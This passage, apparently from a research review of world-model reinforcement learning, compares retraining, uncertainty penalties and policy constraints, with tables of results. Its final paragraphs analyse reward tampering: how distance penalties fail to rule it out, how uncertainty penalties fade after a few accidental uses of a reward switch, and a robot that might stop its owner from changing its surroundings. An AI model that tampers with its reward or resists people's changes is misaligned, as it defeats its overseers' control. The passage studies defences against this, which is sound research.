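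Both groups improved matters by retraining the world model on new data. In the experiments by Jiang and colleagues, the origin of the data mattered more than the amount. These are the average success rates on two sets of simulated tasks:

| Recordings that trained the world model | Success of the resulting policy |
|---|---|
| None (the original policy, without training in a world model) | 50.0% |
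| 1,500 of the original policy | 75.8% |
| 2,500 of the original policy | 77.5% |
| 1,500 of the original policy and 1,000 of the improved one | 82.5% |

The last 1,000 recordings helped most when they showed the improved policy, because that policy visited situations in which the old model was unreliable. *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (2025) proposes a similar remedy for planners that search while acting, which is to train the model on corrected versions of the trajectories the planner proposes. Such repairs are practical because the failures do little harm, as when a robot misses a cube and can try again.

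A planner might also try to detect bad plans before acting on them. *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* (2026) treats failed plans as adversarial examples (inputs that cause a network to make errors) and measures how often two common search methods produce them with published world models. It reports that the models cannot detect these plans. A warning system that relies on the world model may therefore miss the errors that a search is most likely to find.

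### Penalties for uncertainty

A common defence is to train several networks on the same data and treat their disagreement as a measure of uncertainty. Where data are plentiful the networks should agree, and where data are scarce they will often differ. The planner then maximises

predicted reward − λ × disagreement,

where λ sets the strength of the penalty.

Li, Krause and Hutter (2025), in *Offline Robotic World Model*, tested this on ANYmal D, a four-legged robot. (Hutter is the roboticist Marco Hutter, not Marcus Hutter.) They trained five prediction networks on recorded walking data, then trained policies inside the resulting model with different values of λ. With λ at 0.5 or below, the policies earned high rewards in the model but failed on the real dynamics, where the robot often collided with things or couldn't walk. With λ = 1, performance in the model closely matched real performance.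 At 2 or above, the robot often stood still or barely moved.

Zymla, Thiele and Pitz (2026) rebuilt this system in *Adaptive Rollout Truncation Based on Epistemic Uncertainty* and found that a stronger penalty closed the gap between the returns in the world model and in a simulator. A smaller gap doesn't necessarily mean a better policy, because a robot that stands still also gets about as much reward as its model predicts.

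Other penalties have helped moderately. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *HaWMPO*, trained a network to estimate how unrealistic a generated video is, as a score H between 0 and 1, and multiplied the reward by 1 − αH. Average success on simulated tasks was 63.7 per cent, compared with 60.9 per cent for their version of WoVR, which did not retrain the world model. On a real robot, the new policy succeeded in 32 of 40 trials, compared with 27 of 40 for the original policy. The best α was 0.3 for two sets of tasks and 1 for a third, so a designer would have to tune it for each set.

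It is also unclear whether a penalty is the best use of an uncertainty estimate. Ni, Derman and colleagues (2025), in *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, used it to decide when to end a rollout. Their agent, NEUBAY, stops imagining when the disagreement among 100 networks exceeds anything in its data, and otherwise applies no penalty. They then added penalties of different strengths to see whether these would help:

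| Penalty strength | Average score, 12 D4RL locomotion datasets | Average score, 9 NeoRL locomotion datasets |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80.1 | 64.7 |
| 0.04 | 79.8 | 61.5 |
| 0.2 | 80.4 | 59.8 |
| 1 | 73.1 | 58.3 |
| 5 | 57.4 | 42.5 |

The averages combine very different results. On one dataset, a penalty raised the score from 54.2 to 105.8. Heavy penalties did the most harm where the recorded behaviour was poor, since an agent that avoids everything unfamiliar can't improve much on bad examples. Ni and colleagues tuned two settings for each dataset by testing in the real environment, which is common in this field but wouldn't be an option for a designer who can't risk a failed test.

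A penalty for unfamiliar states also changes the agent's objective. An agent with a strong enough penalty would try to keep its surroundings familiar, even when people don't object to a change. For example, a cleaning robot might have a reason to stop its owner from rearranging the furniture.

### Staying near known behaviour

Designers can also restrict how far a policy departs from behaviour they already trust. *Towards VLA-Dreamer* (2026) keeps its robot policy close to a pretrained one and uses short imagined rollouts. Both are meant to limit how much the policy exploits model errors, but they are design choices, not measured results.

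Short rollouts may even make an agent perform worse. When NEUBAY stopped its rollouts earlier, at the 90th percentile of uncertainty on its own data, its average score on the D4RL locomotion datasets fell from 80.1 to 22.5. After a short rollout, most of the estimated return comes from the value function, which tended to overestimate unfamiliar actions. The error limit for MCVL contains the same trade-off, since a longer rollout relies more on the reward predictor and less on the value function. Ni and colleagues had removed the penalties that normally lower the value function's estimates, so the result may not apply to agents that keep them.

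Penalizing distance from a safe policy can also fail to separate tampering from honest improvement. Suppose the safe policy has a return of 6, a better honest policy 10 and a tampering policy 100, and the designer subtracts λ times each policy's distance from the safe one. If the honest policy is at distance 1 and the tampering policy at distance 2, the honest policy scores higher than the safe one only if λ is below 4, and higher than the tampering one only if λ is above 90, so no value of λ makes the honest policy score highest.

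Opryshko and colleagues made this calculation for finished policies in their four gridworlds, using two measures of distance and two ways of turning learned values into a policy. No seed had a suitable λ in Rocks and Diamonds, while 40 to 100 per cent of seeds did in Absent Supervisor, depending on the method. They were comparing a rival approach with their own and didn't train agents with the penalty, but the calculation suggests this defence is weakest where tampering yields the most reward.

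None of the world-model experiments gave a policy access to its own reward channel. Uncertainty penalties would probably discourage a tampering plan that the agent had never tried, because its networks would predict different results. But after a few accidental uses of the rock switch, the networks would all learn to predict its reward of 10, and the penalty would fade. A filter like MCVL could keep those rewards out of the training data, so the networks would never learn to predict them consistently.
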